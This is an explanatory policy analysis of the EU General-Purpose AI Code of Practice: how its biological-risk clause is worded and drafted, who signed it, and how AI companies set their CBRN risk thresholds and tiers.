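# The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the worldwide definition of biological hazard

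## The Code, the AI Act and the Brussels effect

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that build general-purpose AI models and offer them in the European Union. It is meant to help them comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters covers the most capable models and lists four risks that every company following the chapter must assess, the first of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk.

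The Code could affect people outside Europe. In a hypothetical case, a virologist at a university in Nairobi, working on disease surveillance, asks an American company's chatbot why one strain of an animal virus infects human cells more easily than another, and the chatbot declines to answer. The company has its own policy on dangerous biology, and it may also be concerned about its reputation or American law. But if it has signed the Code, it has also committed, under a European regulator's supervision, to assess its model's biological risks and keep them at an acceptable level. Refusing certain questions is one way to do that. It would be hard to establish how much the Code contributed to this refusal, or who decided that her question was too dangerous to answer.

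"Uplift" is the help a model gives someone towards a harmful goal beyond what that person could manage without it. A chatbot that repeats a textbook paragraph gives a trained biologist almost no uplift but might give a beginner more. A "safeguard" is any measure that limits harmful use, such as filtering, training a model to refuse certain requests, or opening up access in stages. The virologist has run into a safeguard, but that doesn't show whether an answer would have given a dangerous person any uplift.

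### Which models the AI Act covers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many kinds of task and that other companies can build into their products. The models behind the well-known chatbots are examples. The Act sets two levels of duty for companies that provide general-purpose models.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. They must also assess and mitigate their models' risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Article 56 is the legal basis for codes of practice, which give companies a detailed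 way to meet their obligations under the other two articles.

"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in everyday speech. The European Commission explains it as risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models and that have a significant impact on the Union market. Because these capabilities can't be measured directly, the Act uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) to train it.

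This is only a presumption, and a provider can contest it for a particular model. The European Commission can also include models below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users, scalability or access to tools, and it can adjust the threshold, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that the 10^25 threshold would last. Their statement opens the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. They wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, and named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years,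 and urged the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures of capability alongside it.

Two features of this definition matter for the virologist. First, the compute threshold measures only the computation used in training, so a model above it falls into the class whether or not it is any good at virology. Second, the legal test concerns effects on the European market, and harm in Kenya alone would not obviously satisfy it. Lawmakers wrote the Act to protect Europeans, and any consequences for a laboratory in Nairobi are incidental.

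### What the Code contains

Drafting of the Code began in July 2024. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the work through three rounds of consultation. The Commission counts more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and rightsholders' groups, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The only governments it mentions are those of the EU's member states.

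The Code has three chapters and twelve commitments. The Transparency and Copyright chapters have one commitment each and are open to all providers of general-purpose models. Under the Transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form describing its model, keeps it up to date and gives it to the AI Office on request. Under the Copyright chapter, a provider adopts a copyright policy, including rules for how its web crawlers treat sites that have opted out.

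The other ten commitments make up the Safety and Security chapter, which is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. A provider that follows this chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. Before it puts a model on the market, it then works through four steps:

- It identifies the systemic risks that could come from the model.
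- It analyses each of those risks, for instance by testing the model.
- It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its own Framework.
- If they are not acceptable, it adds safety or security measures and starts again from the first step.

The provider reports to the AI Office on what it has done. It must repeat the process if the reasons for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold, or if people's use of the model changes substantially.

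The provider has a lot of freedom in the third step, because it defines the "systemic risk tiers" that the criteria must include. These tiers are measurable levels, usually based on what a model can do. The provider has much less freedom in the first step, because the chapter's appendix lists four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must take through the process. They are CBRN risk, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The biological part of the list concerns help with weapons and accidents, and its wording leaves much open to interpretation.

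The drafters did have people like the virologist in mind. In one of the chapter's recitals, the introductory statements that guide how to read the rest, they acknowledge that good safety methods target the danger and preserve useful abilities. The example in the Future of Life Institute copy is "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". They also concede that this precision takes more technical effort than blunter methods. The recital gives no figure for how many legitimate questions a company may refuse.

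### What a signature is worth in law

Unlike the Act, the Code is not binding. The European Commission states that it "does not impose obligations." A company can sign or withdraw at any time. It can also leave out a chapter, but then has to show compliance with that part of the Act in some other way. Any fine has to be for a breach of the Act, since a company that departs from the Code has broken only its own commitment.

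Signing the Code gives providers an easier way to prove compliance. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. From then on, in the Commission's words, providers "may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55". For those that do, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

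Relying on the Code does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", although some commentary describes it that way. In EU product law, that presumption means that the authorities must treat a product as lawful unless they can show otherwise. It normally attaches to harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this July, uses the phrase in this sense in its provisions on high-risk AI systems. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act, a provider of a general-purpose model may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but the presumption comes with a harmonised standard.

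Lawyers and journalists have differed on whether signing the Code provides legal certainty. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* advised that it does not, because adherence is voluntary and is not in itself "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A news report, The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, mentioned "the legal certainty provided to a signatory". The Commission promises signatories more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance by other methods, but not complete certainty. A signatory could follow every measure in the safety and security chapter and still, in principle, be found in breach of Article 55.

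The July 2026 amendment also changed Article 56. Previously the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act and so give it "general validity within the Union", as PPC Land reported in 2025. The new paragraph 6 omits that power. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board (the body that represents the member states), and publish its assessment. This leaves the Code as a voluntary document that the Commission has found adequate.

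The duties took effect in stages. Articles 53 and 55 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Code came out. For the first year, the AI Office offered to work with signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice and to treat them as acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among them, and the Commission can now also impose fines. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The enforcement powers are about two months old, so companies did most of their work under the Code before the Commission could fine them.

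### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was slightly shorter in September 2026, and the Commission does not explain the difference there. Meta is not on the list because it declined to sign.

| Position | Companies | How they show compliance with Article 55 |
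|---|---|---|
| Signed the Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, Domyn, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta | Through the Safety and Security chapter, if they have a model in the systemic-risk class |
| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI | Through the same chapter |
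| Declined to sign | Meta | By other adequate means |

A company on the list does not necessarily have a model with systemic risk. Many of these firms are small, and a provider without such a model can choose whether to apply the safety chapter. The few companies at the frontier matter most for biology, and nearly all the large American ones have accepted the chapter. xAI called the rest of the Code "overreach", according to TechInformed, but it has accepted the same commitments on biological risk as Google and OpenAI.

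Meta's objection was broader. TechInformed reports that the company considered the Code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path". The same report noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are still missing from the current list. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

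That accusation is hard to reconcile with the word "voluntary", but not signing has disadvantages. A company that does not sign must still meet Article 55 for any model in the class. The European Commission expects it to report the measures it has taken and explain why they are sufficient, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi adds that signatories can expect smaller fines. A non-signatory can argue that a different approach is just as good, but it may well have to explain its treatment of biological risk by reference to the Code's list.

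### The Brussels effect

None of this gives the AI Office authority over a chatbot's answers in Nairobi, but European rules can still spread beyond Europe. This is usually called "the Brussels effect", and it takes two forms.

The de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies apply an EU rule worldwide because one standard suits them better than several. In the virologist's case, the American company would have built its biological safeguards partly to satisfy the Code and then kept them on for all users, since a separate version for Kenya would cost more than it was worth. The de jure Brussels effect occurs when other governments copy an EU rule into their own law. If Kenya's parliament adopted the Code's list of risks, the refusal would rest on a Kenyan statute, which Kenyan voters could at least try to change.

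European officials and experts have been open about wanting this kind of influence. The European Commission writes on its *AI Act* overview page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". The safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs called their text "the best framework of its kind in the world" and hoped it could be a starting point for global standards.

Ambition alone is not evidence of a Brussels effect, and the de facto form is particularly difficult to prove. If a chatbot refuses the same question in Nairobi and in Paris, the company may have extended a European rule to all its users, or it may have set its own worldwide policy before the Code existed and then described that policy to the AI Office. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what companies were doing before July 2025 and what they changed afterwards. The de jure form is easier to check because a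 copied rule appears in published law.

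## What the Code says about biological weapons, and what it leaves open

The Code deals with biological weapons in two sentences, which also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are in Appendix 1.4 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which lists four specified systemic risks. The first is defined as "risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents".

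The second sentence gives two examples, "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved". Both apply to the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of "related weapons or materials".

A signatory has to turn these two sentences into tests, thresholds and safeguards. Whether the virologist in Nairobi gets an answer depends partly on how an American company interprets a handful of words, several of which the chapter's glossary does not define.

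### The clause, phrase by phrase

"Malicious actor" is one of the terms without an entry. It could mean a lone amateur, a trained microbiologist with a grudge, a terrorist group or a government's weapons programme, and a model that helps one of them may be useless to another. An explanation of basic laboratory methods might help a beginner a lot but would be no use to a state laboratory, which might gain instead from a model that outperforms its own scientists on a hard design problem.

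The clause's two examples roughly match these two cases. "Barriers to entry" suggests newcomers who could not do the work without help, and "potential impact" suggests people who already could but would do more damage with help. Since the clause covers both, a company can't dismiss the risk by showing that its model helps only experts or only beginners.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, the drafters described an adversary much more precisely. Signatories must protect their models from theft, and the glossary describes one kind of attacker they should expect as the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on the operation. The biological clause has no such profile. Signatories write their own "systemic risk scenarios", which describe how a harm might come about. When they test the model, they must be at least as good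 at drawing out its abilities as the misusers in those scenarios. In practice, the company chooses which malicious actor it tests its model against.

"Significantly" needs a baseline, and the clause doesn't give one. Suppose a company gives two groups of biology students the same questions, and the group with the chatbot gets 30% right while the group with a search engine gets 20% right. If the second group had no internet access and got only 5% right, the same chatbot would seem to give far more help. If the second group used last year's chatbot, the difference might disappear. The difference between 30% and 20% could also be statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, and still be too small to help anyone build a weapon.

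Two provisions point towards a comparison with other models. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Articles 3(64) and 3(65), ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On this reading, help that any older chatbot could give is not a systemic risk. Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a company skip some steps, such as independent external evaluation, for a "similarly safe or safer model". A new model can qualify if it scores no higher than an earlier reference model on relevant benchmarks and the company foresees no materially different danger from it. The reference model may be one that was already on the market when the Code came out, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The help that such a model gives can therefore serve as a baseline, although the Code does not present it as the general meaning of "significantly".

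The word "accidents" extends the clause to people who mean no harm. A researcher, student or hobbyist could follow a model's advice and begin work that their laboratory can't safely contain. The first example in the clause mentions only malicious actors, so accidents have to fit under the second example or the general definition. Samwald and colleagues do not explain the word. The definition of systemic risk limits the clause to harm that can spread at scale, so an escape that started an epidemic would qualify, but the infection of one laboratory worker hardly would.

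Suppose the company checked the virologist's identity and was satisfied that she had no bad intentions. That would answer the concern about attacks but do much less about accidents, because a well-meaning researcher can still work in an unsafe laboratory. A company that took accidents seriously might also want to know about her training and facilities, or be more reluctant to help anyone with certain work.

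The phrase "related weapons or materials" is also broad. It plainly covers a pathogen culture, but it is less clear whether it covers laboratory equipment, a piece of DNA that is harmless by itself, or the digital file of a genetic sequence. "Use" of materials could even describe ordinary research with a dangerous virus, but the first sentence of the clause excludes routine science because it requires the use to relate to an attack or an accident.

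### No list and no number

The clause names no pathogen, toxin, genetic sequence, laboratory technique or forbidden topic, and it contains no number, such as a test score or a percentage increase in someone's chance of success. The chapter does give numbers for procedure. A signatory must report a death involving its model within 10 days. An evaluation team should usually have at least 20 business days, and the signatory must give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

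Appendix 1.3.1, the closest the chapter comes to a list of dangerous abilities, sets out fourteen model capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk. Item (2) covers CBRN capabilities and "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities", but it does not specify which biological abilities count as CBRN capabilities.

It does confirm that the clause is about what a model can do. The Code does not classify individual questions or facts as hazardous. A signatory considers what the whole model makes possible, including in versions with few or no safeguards, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can then choose among safeguards, including refusal, so two signatories could treat the virologist's question in opposite ways and both comply.

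Each signatory writes its own list of topics its model should refuse. Before releasing a model, the company gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which has to include the "topics on which the model is intended to refuse instructions". The company has to publish only a summary of the report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

Export-control law instead lists specific items. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports, maintains common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment. The EU includes similar entries in Annex I of its dual-use regulation, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need authorisation to send a listed item out of the EU. Anyone can check the annex to see whether it includes a particular virus.

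A list makes a rule predictable. The virologist could look up her virus, and if she thought the entry was a mistake, she would know which governments were responsible for it. Two companies using the same list would probably reach similar results. However, lists of organisms and equipment are better suited to shipments than to conversations. A model might contribute most to a weapon through a general skill, such as working out why an experiment failed, that isn't tied to any listed organism. A list also can't name an organism that nobody has made yet, and governments take time to agree on changes. A company that simply turned a list into a filter would also block questions about vaccines and diagnostic tests for the listed diseases.

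A definition based on uplift follows the harm more closely. A company has little reason to withhold a fact that gives almost no uplift, even if it concerns a dangerous organism. The definition covers new techniques without amendment, as soon as a model can give dangerous help with them. But nobody can apply it just by reading it. Someone has to run experiments, choose a baseline and decide how much help is too much. Under the Code, the company does this first and then reports to the AI Office. The virologist has no access to the full results, and the outcome may change with the next version of the model.

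The Code's chairs and vice-chairs gave general reasons for avoiding fixed criteria, though not for biology in particular. In the drafting principles of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wanted to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics" because companies might find ways around them, and they wanted a text that could keep up with the technology. A list of pathogens would be a proxy for danger and would need frequent updates. But the same principles call for providers to have "a clear understanding of how to meet Measures", which is difficult when "significantly" is undefined.

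### Provisions that guide interpretation

Recital (i) of the chapter is the main guide for doubtful cases. Under it, the list of risks is to be interpreted in good faith and in light of two definitions from the AI Act. One defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In biology, the result is very sensitive to guesswork. If an engineered epidemic would kill ten million people and a model raises its probability by one in a million, the model adds ten expected deaths. If the increase is one in ten thousand, it adds a thousand. No experiment with students and chatbots could reliably distinguish these two cases.

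The second definition, of systemic risk in Article 3(65), excludes minor harms and widely available help from the clause. It doesn't allow a company to drop CBRN risk from its assessment, because signatories must assess the four specified risks whatever their own analysis of the model suggests. The definition can therefore only influence how they understand those risks.

Recital (i) also recommends "purposive interpretation", which means reading unclear wording according to the text's aim. The aim here is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which would give a lawyer a reason to prefer a broad meaning of "materials" over a narrow one. Any AI Office guidance on the Act would also be relevant to the interpretation.

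Recital (g) refers to the precautionary principle, which supports action against a serious danger before the scientific evidence is complete. The principle fits the state of the evidence on biological uplift fairly well, but the recital's only specific consequence is that signatories should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. The Code already lists CBRN risk, so the recital changes little for that risk. The recital may still encourage a company to choose a wider safety margin when its test results are ambiguous.

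Recital (f) favours the virologist only weakly. Its example about biomedical capabilities is part of a statement on innovation, which presents developing targeted safeguards as one way to advance the state of the art. The recital also allows some loss of useful capability, since it rules out only "unduly" reducing it.

She could find a better argument in the glossary. Signatories must adopt "appropriate" safety mitigations, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. If a company could achieve the same safety with a narrower filter, a broad one would not be necessary. But the chapter has no procedure through which a user could make this argument. Regulators are also more likely to question a company about biological safety for refusing too little than for refusing too much.

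### How the wording grew broader

Part of the clause comes from Recital 110 of the Act, which mentions CBRN risks among those that international approaches had identified, including the possibility that AI could lower barriers to entry for people seeking weapons. The Code cites that recital when it introduces the four specified risks.

The first draft of the Code appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third followed in March 2025 and the final text in July. The biological clause changed considerably between the early drafts and the final text.

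| | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Weapons attacks | Weapons attacks | Attacks or accidents |
| Example of what a model might do | Enable attacks through work on weapons | Significantly lower barriers to entry for malicious actors | Significantly lower those barriers, or significantly increase the impact achieved |
| Activities | Development, design, acquisition, use | Development, design, acquisition, use | The same four, plus release and distribution |
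| Objects | Weapons | Weapons | Related weapons or materials |
| Protection for research | None in the clause | A note on legitimate research and beneficial applications | None in the clause, but an example in recital (f) |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) added the word "significantly", which narrowed the clause by excluding small amounts of help. Most of the later changes widened it, extending it to accidents, greater impact and materials that are not yet weapons.

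The loss of the December note matters most to legitimate scientists. Under the note, the CBRN category was "without prejudice to legitimate scientific research and beneficial applications in related domains", meaning that it left them unaffected. The December draft also stated, in its list of dangerous capabilities, that a model could have these capabilities without posing a systemic risk. The final text's list calls them "potential" sources of risk but omits that explanation.

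Recital (f) does not fully replace the note, which excluded legitimate research from the clause, because it deals with how precise a safeguard should be. The recitals at the front of the safety section in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covered good-faith interpretation and precaution in much the same form as the final text, but included nothing on biomedical capabilities. Elsewhere in that draft, the chairs had left some material for future recitals, so the idea behind recital (f) may predate the final list.

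In December, the AI Office also argued, in a box printed in the second draft, that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code. It suggested that the list of risks "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines. The drafters kept the list in the Code.

### Who influenced the text

The AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests at stake. It also sought gender and geographic balance. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, which covered the list of risks, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical safeguards.

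The first call for views on the Code, which closed in September 2024, received 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts received 354 and 336. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the plenary planned after the first draft had nearly 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants across the whole process.

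These figures are weak evidence of how closely anyone discussed biology. The EU AI Office's feedback form for the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), gave participants until 28 November to respond, two weeks after publication. It allowed 2,000 characters each for comments on transparency and copyright but only 500, or roughly 80 words, for comments on the list of systemic risks, although participants could attach documents. This part of the form had a separate question about sexual abuse material but none about biological weapons.

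The AI Office kept the responses confidential, which makes it difficult for outsiders to find out who proposed adding accidents or who wanted to remove the note on research. Some organisations published their views anyway, including the AI platform Hugging Face, whose comments on systemic risks appear in *EU AI Act* (2024).

The most serious criticism of the process came shortly before the final text. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access by holding bilateral meetings with them and showing only them the latest version. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit. They argued that some people in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by whether large companies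 signed it. This gave the companies leverage, because they could threaten not to sign.

Their article is an opinion piece that doesn't discuss biology or identify a passage that changed because of the meetings. Some special access was public knowledge, since the chairs listed workshops for providers among the features of the process, but the allegation of exclusive access to a draft goes further.

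The published texts give mixed evidence on the allegation that companies obtained a lighter Code. The safety section had sixteen commitments in March and ten in July, which fits the allegation but also the chairs' stated plan to simplify. The biological clause, however, covers more than it did in December. But companies may have had less reason to resist a broad clause, because each would define its own risk tiers.

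There was also a dispute about which risks to prioritize. The first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second listed five, still including discrimination, but placed risks such as privacy infringement and surveillance in a group for signatories to consider. The final list has four, without discrimination. Risks to fundamental rights remain one of the chapter's five general types of risk, so signatories have to consider them. But a signatory fully assesses a particular rights risk only if its own analysis identifies that risk as systemic, while the full assessment is automatic for CBRN risks.

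Digital-rights groups objected to this ranking during the drafting. Discrimination by automated systems already affects people in Europe, while the case for biological risk relies heavily on forecasts. The argument for the ranking is that a few people could cause a biological disaster, it could spread quickly, and nobody could reverse it. The December draft listed all three features among its criteria for selecting systemic risks. Discrimination also tends to arise when an employer or a bank uses an AI system for a particular decision, and other parts of the AI Act deal with many of those uses.

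The December criteria also favoured risks that major international frameworks already recognised, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and reports from the United Nations and the OECD. The drafters also considered whether providers, scientists or others had shown that at least some aspects of a risk could be assessed. They therefore took earlier work by AI companies into account, and since leading companies were already testing their models for biological misuse, this counted in favour of putting CBRN risk on the list. The criteria don't explain why discrimination was later dropped, since it was still on the list in December.

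## How companies turn the clause into thresholds

The biological clause sets no numerical threshold, so each signatory has to decide for itself when a model has become too dangerous, following Measures 2.2 to 4.1 of the Safety and Security chapter. The levels it chooses matter a great deal to the virologist in Nairobi, because companies usually tighten their safeguards once they believe a model has reached one.

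### From scenarios to an estimate

Measure 2.2 requires only that a signatory's scenarios be "appropriate" in number and level of detail. A company whose scenarios describe only a science graduate with no laboratory experience will test how much its model helps beginners and may learn little about how much it could help experts.

The company also gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as forecasts, expert interviews and records of past incidents. The suggested methods in the Future of Life Institute copy include a market analysis of what other available models can do, which a company could use as its baseline.

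Measure 3.2 then calls for model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", including some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. Its examples range from question-and-answer sets to human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Question sets are easy to run on every new version, while uplift studies need participants, weeks of work and experts to grade the results. Uplift studies aren't compulsory, but a company that doesn't run them might struggle to call its testing state-of-the-art if its competitors do.

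To get from a good score on virology questions to an estimate of harm, a company first does risk modelling under Measure 3.3, using its scenarios to explain how the model's abilities could lead to an attack or an accident. Under Measure 3.4, it then estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word, and the Code gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples. If one company reported a range of expected deaths and another reported "moderate", both would be using a permitted format, but nobody could tell from the two reports which model was more dangerous.

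Outsiders can check some of this after release. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory gives independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days.

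### The provider defines the tiers

Measure 4.1 is the point at which a company decides how much risk is too much. For CBRN risk, it has to define systemic risk tiers that meet three conditions:

- The company defines them in terms of what the model can do, although it may add other metrics, such as risk estimates.
- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

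A company can use other criteria for a risk outside the Code's list of four if tiers don't suit that risk. CBRN is on the list, so a signatory can't avoid tiers by arguing that biology is too hard to measure that way.

In its Framework, the company justifies its choice of tiers, describes the safeguards it would need at each one, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Signatories have discussed how to make these forecasts. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants in the Commission's Signatory Taskforce considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry-wide view.

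Because the rule requires a tier that the company's model has not yet reached, companies have to keep writing new tiers as their models improve. Without the rule, a company whose model had passed every tier in its policy would have nothing left to measure the next model against.

The company must also leave a safety margin. Suppose it decides that a score of 60 on some biology test marks a tier, and its model scores 55. The testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, users may later find ways to get more from it, and some safeguards may fail. The margin has to account for these uncertainties and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The Code doesn't fix the margin's size, so the company would have to decide whether five points is enough.

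A model that reaches a tier is not automatically banned from the market, because safeguards can make the risk acceptable. Until they do, Measure 4.2 requires the company to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary.

Companies know their own models best, which is a reason to let them write the tiers. But a company that sets a strict threshold may have to pay for more safeguards and lose customers to a competitor with a looser one.

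*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had used this freedom to stay vague. The researchers, from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The study also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, others could follow.

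These scores need some caution because the benchmark came from work by SaferAI's own staff, and the researchers scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. A framework that followed the Code's structure would also not necessarily be strong. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework that draws mainly on the safety chapter and includes a section on risk tiers, but METR warns that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

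### What the companies have written

Several large developers have published their biological thresholds, although the unredacted Frameworks that signatories give the AI Office may contain more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compares the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), written by Amazon researchers, sets out more detailed criteria. It draws on the safety frameworks of several companies, including Amazon's, to specify who should take part in an uplift study and what the researchers should compare.

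| Threshold | Who receives the help | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | None in the wording | Chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (April 2026 wording) | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | None in the wording | Damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
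| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does all the work itself | None in the wording | A highly dangerous new threat, or a model that needs no human help |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | "Reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
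| Amazon researchers' study criteria | People with some training in the field but no degree in it | Public tools such as a search engine | At least 100 casualties |

Anthropic has changed its policy more often than the others. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic change log, 2026), so the CB-2 wording in the table comes from an earlier version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved to version 3.4 on 8 July. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the July comparison used older documents, from April and September 2025.

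The lower thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all concern someone with limited skills or resources who wants a weapon of a known kind, but companies differ on who counts as a beginner. Anthropic's description of a basic technical background includes people with undergraduate degrees in science or engineering. Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues, excludes anyone who has finished a degree in biology or a related field and requires at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology. A recent biology graduate would therefore count as a beginner at Anthropic but be too well trained for Amazon's study.

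The virologist has far more training than any of these people. A company that adds safeguards because its model has reached CB-1 or High is worried about the help a beginner might get, but its filter may not be able to identify who is asking.

The thresholds differ more in their baselines than in the actors they cover. OpenAI compares its models with what was available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots, so help that every chatbot already gives can still count towards High. Gupta and colleagues compared the model with internet access through a traditional search engine, and their definition refers to publicly available research and tools. If a free chatbot is a public tool, that baseline will rise every year. Anthropic's wording has no explicit baseline, so "significantly" raises the same problem as it does in the Code.

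The amount of harm also varies between thresholds. Amazon's criteria begin at 100 casualties, while CB-2 concerned damage far beyond that of a pandemic that killed millions. California's frontier AI law, SB-53, sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anterola and colleagues point out that a threshold for mass-casualty attacks could exclude attacks that the California law already covers.

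Some of these policies fit Measure 4.1's rule about an unreached tier better than others. Google DeepMind had only one published CBRN threshold and assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below it. If a later model reached that threshold, the company would need to add a higher one. OpenAI has a Critical tier above High, but Anterola and colleagues note that its published evaluations don't yet specify what would show that a model had reached Critical.

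Meta and xAI have also published frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared the July and August 2025 versions with Measure 4.1. Meta's document reserved its highest level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model offering help that was available elsewhere would not qualify. xAI's included a limit on how often its model may answer restricted questions, fewer than 1 in 20. That limit is easy to measure, but it describes how well a safeguard works. As a signatory to the safety chapter, xAI also needs the tiers the Code requires, which are based on what the model can do. Neither this comparison nor the July 2026 study includes Mistral AI, the French signatory.

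### Whether a threshold is measurable

Anthropic has acknowledged that its own thresholds are hard to apply. In the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Anterola and colleagues quote this passage and add that the policy in force at the time did not fix in advance which test results would settle the question. Instead, the company had to make a compelling argument that the model did not significantly raise the chance of an individual or small team causing a catastrophe.

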